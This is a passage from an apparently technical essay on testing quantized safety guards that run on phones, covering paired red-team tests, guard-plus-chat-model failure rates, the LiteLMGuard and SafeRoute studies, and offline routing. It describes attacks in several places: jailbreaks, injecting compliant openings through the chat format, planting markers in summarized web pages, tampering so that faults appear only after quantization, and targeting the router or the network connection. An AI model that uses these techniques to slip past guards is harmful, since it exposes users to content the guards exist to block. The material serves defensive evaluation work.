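The red team should have the build's weights and scores, because a real attacker could get them. It should attack the original with the same access, time and number of attempts. For example, the team could try to get each of 250 harmful requests past both versions. The paired test then works as before, with requests in place of prompts.

A team that attacks the original guard first will be better practised by the time it attacks the device build. Starting half of the requests on each version balances this effect. Someone also has to confirm that each successful prompt still asks for something harmful, since a guard is right to pass one that doesn't.

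Recording the number of attempts per successful attack is also useful, because success rates will barely distinguish the two versions if both eventually fail on nearly every request. If automated attacks do much worse against the on-device build, the developer should check whether rounding has only disrupted the search for adversarial inputs, as it did in some image classifiers, without making the guard more robust.

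### The guard and the chat model together

When a guard screens only the prompts, a harmful answer reaches the user if the guard misses the request and the chat model complies. Testing the models separately doesn't measure how often both happen, so they should also be tested together. Suppose the guard misses 10% of harmful requests and the chat model complies with 20%. If the failures are independent, 2% of harmful requests get a harmful answer. If the chat model complies with every request the guard misses, the figure is 10%. Compression could make the system less safe without changing either model's score, by making their failures overlap more. The combined test should also include harmless requests, because either model can refuse them.

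Testers need to count invalid replies separately from safe ones. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, one 8-bit version of the chat model Gemma-7B gave no unsafe replies, compared with 6.9% for the original, but 99.8% of the 8-bit version's replies were invalid. Testers should also record the sampling temperature, because safety evaluations tend to treat it as a fixed detail, as Prasad and Pal point out.

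The chat format is another weak point on a device. An app joins the system's instructions, the user's message and the start of the model's reply into one text, with markers between them. Whoever controls that text can write words into the model's turn. Park, Kim and Lee did this to GGUF builds in *Quantization Breaks the Format* (2026). According to Kaya's summary, they inserted compliant openings, and failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. *QuantiBias* also describes these attacks as breaking 2-bit builds of small on-device models.

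Kaya doesn't consider a forced opening a realistic attack on local weights, because anyone with the weights can remove the safety training directly. It matters more when the attacker controls only some of the text, such as a web page that the app summarizes. A tester can check whether the app treats markers inside such text as ordinary characters, and whether the guard reads the same conversation as the chat model. The guard can read the wrong text even without an attacker, as in the "None" error in *SafeRoute*, where it judged text that the user never wrote.

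### Repeating the tests

Repeating validation takes more work on phones because one model may need several files. The model card for *gemma 4 e2b hexagon*, a version of Google's Gemma 4 for Qualcomm phone chips, reports verification separately for two generations of chip. For the older one, it lists two files for generating text, one of which also stores the key-value cache in 8 bits. The developer checked on a physical device that the output matched a floating-point reference token for token on a prompt about the capital of France. This is a good test of the conversion, but a build can match on an easy prompt and still differ on prompts near a guard's threshold.

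A developer can automatically run the paired test and the fixed attack prompts after each update to the file, the template, the runtime or the phone's operating system. Red-teaming takes people and time, so the developer might reserve a full round for updates that change the guard's scores. Replaying the previous round's successful attacks is a useful regression test, but those prompts were not adapted to the new version.

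### LiteLMGuard as a test case

LiteLMGuard (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few safeguards whose developers tested it on real phones. They fine-tuned ELECTRA, a text classifier with 15 million parameters, to decide whether a chat model should answer a prompt. LiteLMGuard is mainly meant to protect people who download a quantized chat model whose safety has failed, perhaps because someone tampered with it so that the fault appears only after quantization. Such a user asks harmful questions without a jailbreak.

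The filter classified 97.75% of prompts correctly on its own dataset. The published percentages fit a test set of 488 prompts, with 4 errors on one class and 7 on the other. Nakka and colleagues then put the filter in front of seven quantized chat models in an Android app. They tested this setup with 50 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 120 from another public set, first in plain wording and then disguised with two known jailbreak methods.

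Without the filter, three of the chat models gave unsafe replies to more than 80% of the plain requests. The filter cut unsafe replies by at least 87% on average, and with it in place, one of the jailbreak methods produced no unsafe replies. It added about 135 milliseconds per prompt on three phones. Only ShieldGemma, a guard hundreds of times larger, was more accurate.

| Step | What Nakka and colleagues report |
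|---|---|
| Build against original | No comparison, for either the filter or the chat models |
| Recall at a fixed false positive rate, by hazard and language | Overall results only |
| Fresh attack prompts | Public prompts, separate from the training data |
| Attacks fitted to the build | None fitted to the filter |
| Guard and chat model together | Yes, with seven chat models |
| Repeat after changes | No repeat tests, and the filter's training is static |

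The combined test is a strength, but using seven chat models tests the filter only once per prompt. The filter reads only the prompt, so its verdict is the same whichever chat model follows. The perfect result against one jailbreak method therefore rests on 170 prompts. Even if those prompts were all independent, the true miss rate could be as high as 1.7%.

All of these prompts were also harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The only evidence about false alarms comes from the 488 prompts in the filter's own dataset. Because Nakka and colleagues counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as unsafe, the unsafe-reply rates without the filter may include some garbled or useless answers. The results support putting a small filter on a phone, at least against plain requests, but they don't show how long it would hold up against someone trying to get past it.

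Among the large technology companies, Meta has published the most relevant figures. Its paper on Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 reports F1 scores and false positive rates for English and eight other languages. This covers part of the second step, but the paper contains no attack test. For the safeguards built into Apple's and Google's phones, attack results from before and after compression are hard to find.

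### SafeRoute and the larger guard

A small guard can pass some prompts to a larger one. In *SafeRoute*, Lee and colleagues pair Llama Guard 3-1B with an 8-billion-parameter guard and train a small network, the router, to choose between them. They label a training example "hard" if the small guard gets it wrong and the large one gets it right. Every other example is "easy", including those that both guards get wrong, because the large guard wouldn't help with them. The router takes as input the small guard's internal representation of the last token, which the small guard already computes.

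On one test set, the small guard had an F1 of 0.670 and the large guard 0.709. A perfect router would have reached 0.815 while sending only 5.3% of items to the large guard. It could beat the large guard because the two guards make different mistakes. The real router scored 0.731. Over all six test sets, it sent about 20% of items to the large guard and averaged 0.755, compared with 0.672 for the small guard alone.

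Sending the large guard the items on which the small guard is unsure works less well than using the router. The average F1 for identifying hard items was 0.35 when items were chosen by uncertainty and 0.50 with the router. A small guard's uncertainty doesn't indicate whether the large guard would do better.

For a safeguard, F1 hides an important detail. The table shows recall with each of the two large guards that Lee and colleagues tried.

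| Test set | Small guard alone | Routed to Llama Guard 3-8B | Routed to Granite Guardian 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, prompts | 69.0% | 68.2% | 87.0% |
| WildGuardMix, replies | 66.3% | 64.5% | 71.0% |
| ToxicChat | 55.2% | 57.0% | 82.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 80.1% | 82.9% | 91.2% |
| HarmBench | 85.7% | 89.7% | 87.3% |

With Llama Guard 3-8B, recall barely changed on average, so most of the gain in F1 came from fewer false alarms. Granite Guardian caught far more of the harmful prompts, but on XSTest, which isn't in the table, recall with it fell from 83.3% to 80.3%. A developer who wants fewer misses should choose the larger guard for its recall.

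Routing also saves less time than one might expect from the 20% figure. On a server processor, the small guard took 11 seconds to process WildGuardMix's prompts, the large one took 51, and the routed pair took 25. On a phone, reaching the server would add to the routed pair's time.

The experiments used an uncompressed small guard. Quantizing it would change the representation that the router takes as input, so a developer would need to retrain the router on the quantized build, or at least retest it. The router also gives attackers a new target. A prompt that it classifies as easy never reaches the large guard, so the red team should attack the two guards together, with the router in place.

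Without a network connection, the router can still identify hard items, but the phone has nowhere to send them. The app could block them all, which might refuse about a fifth of messages if real traffic resembled the benchmarks. It could accept the small guard's verdict, which gives up the benefit of routing. It could also hold the message until the phone reconnects, or run a larger guard locally if the phone has enough memory and the user can wait. Because an attacker can switch off the connection, the offline mode needs its own full test, and the system's protection is limited by that result. Sending hard prompts to a server also gives up some of the privacy that led the developer to put the guard on the phone.

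### Slow updates, little monitoring and users who control the weights

A developer who learns of a new attack can update a guard on a server for everyone at once, but a guard on phones is fixed only when each user installs the update, and an attacker can decline it. A new threshold is easier to send out than new weights because it is a single number, but it still needs testing for false alarms. Nakka and colleagues list static training as a limitation of their filter, because the filter may misjudge prompts unlike those in its training data.

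The developer may also not find out about the attack. *MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak defense for quantized models, notes that on-device models typically run without a separate guard or monitoring from a server. Even when a phone has a guard, collecting the prompts it missed would expose users' private messages. Counts of blocked messages reveal less about users, but they can't show misses, because the guard labels a successful attack as safe, just as it does an ordinary prompt. Developers therefore have to rely more on tests before release than they would for a guard on a server.

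Someone with full control of the phone can replace the guard, change its threshold or call the chat model directly, so a more robust guard wouldn't stop them, whether or not it was compressed. A guard on a device can still protect users who don't want harmful content, children using a locked-down phone, or an assistant that reads untrusted web pages and messages. Robustness matters there because the attacker can study a copy of the guard on another phone but can't remove it from the victim's.
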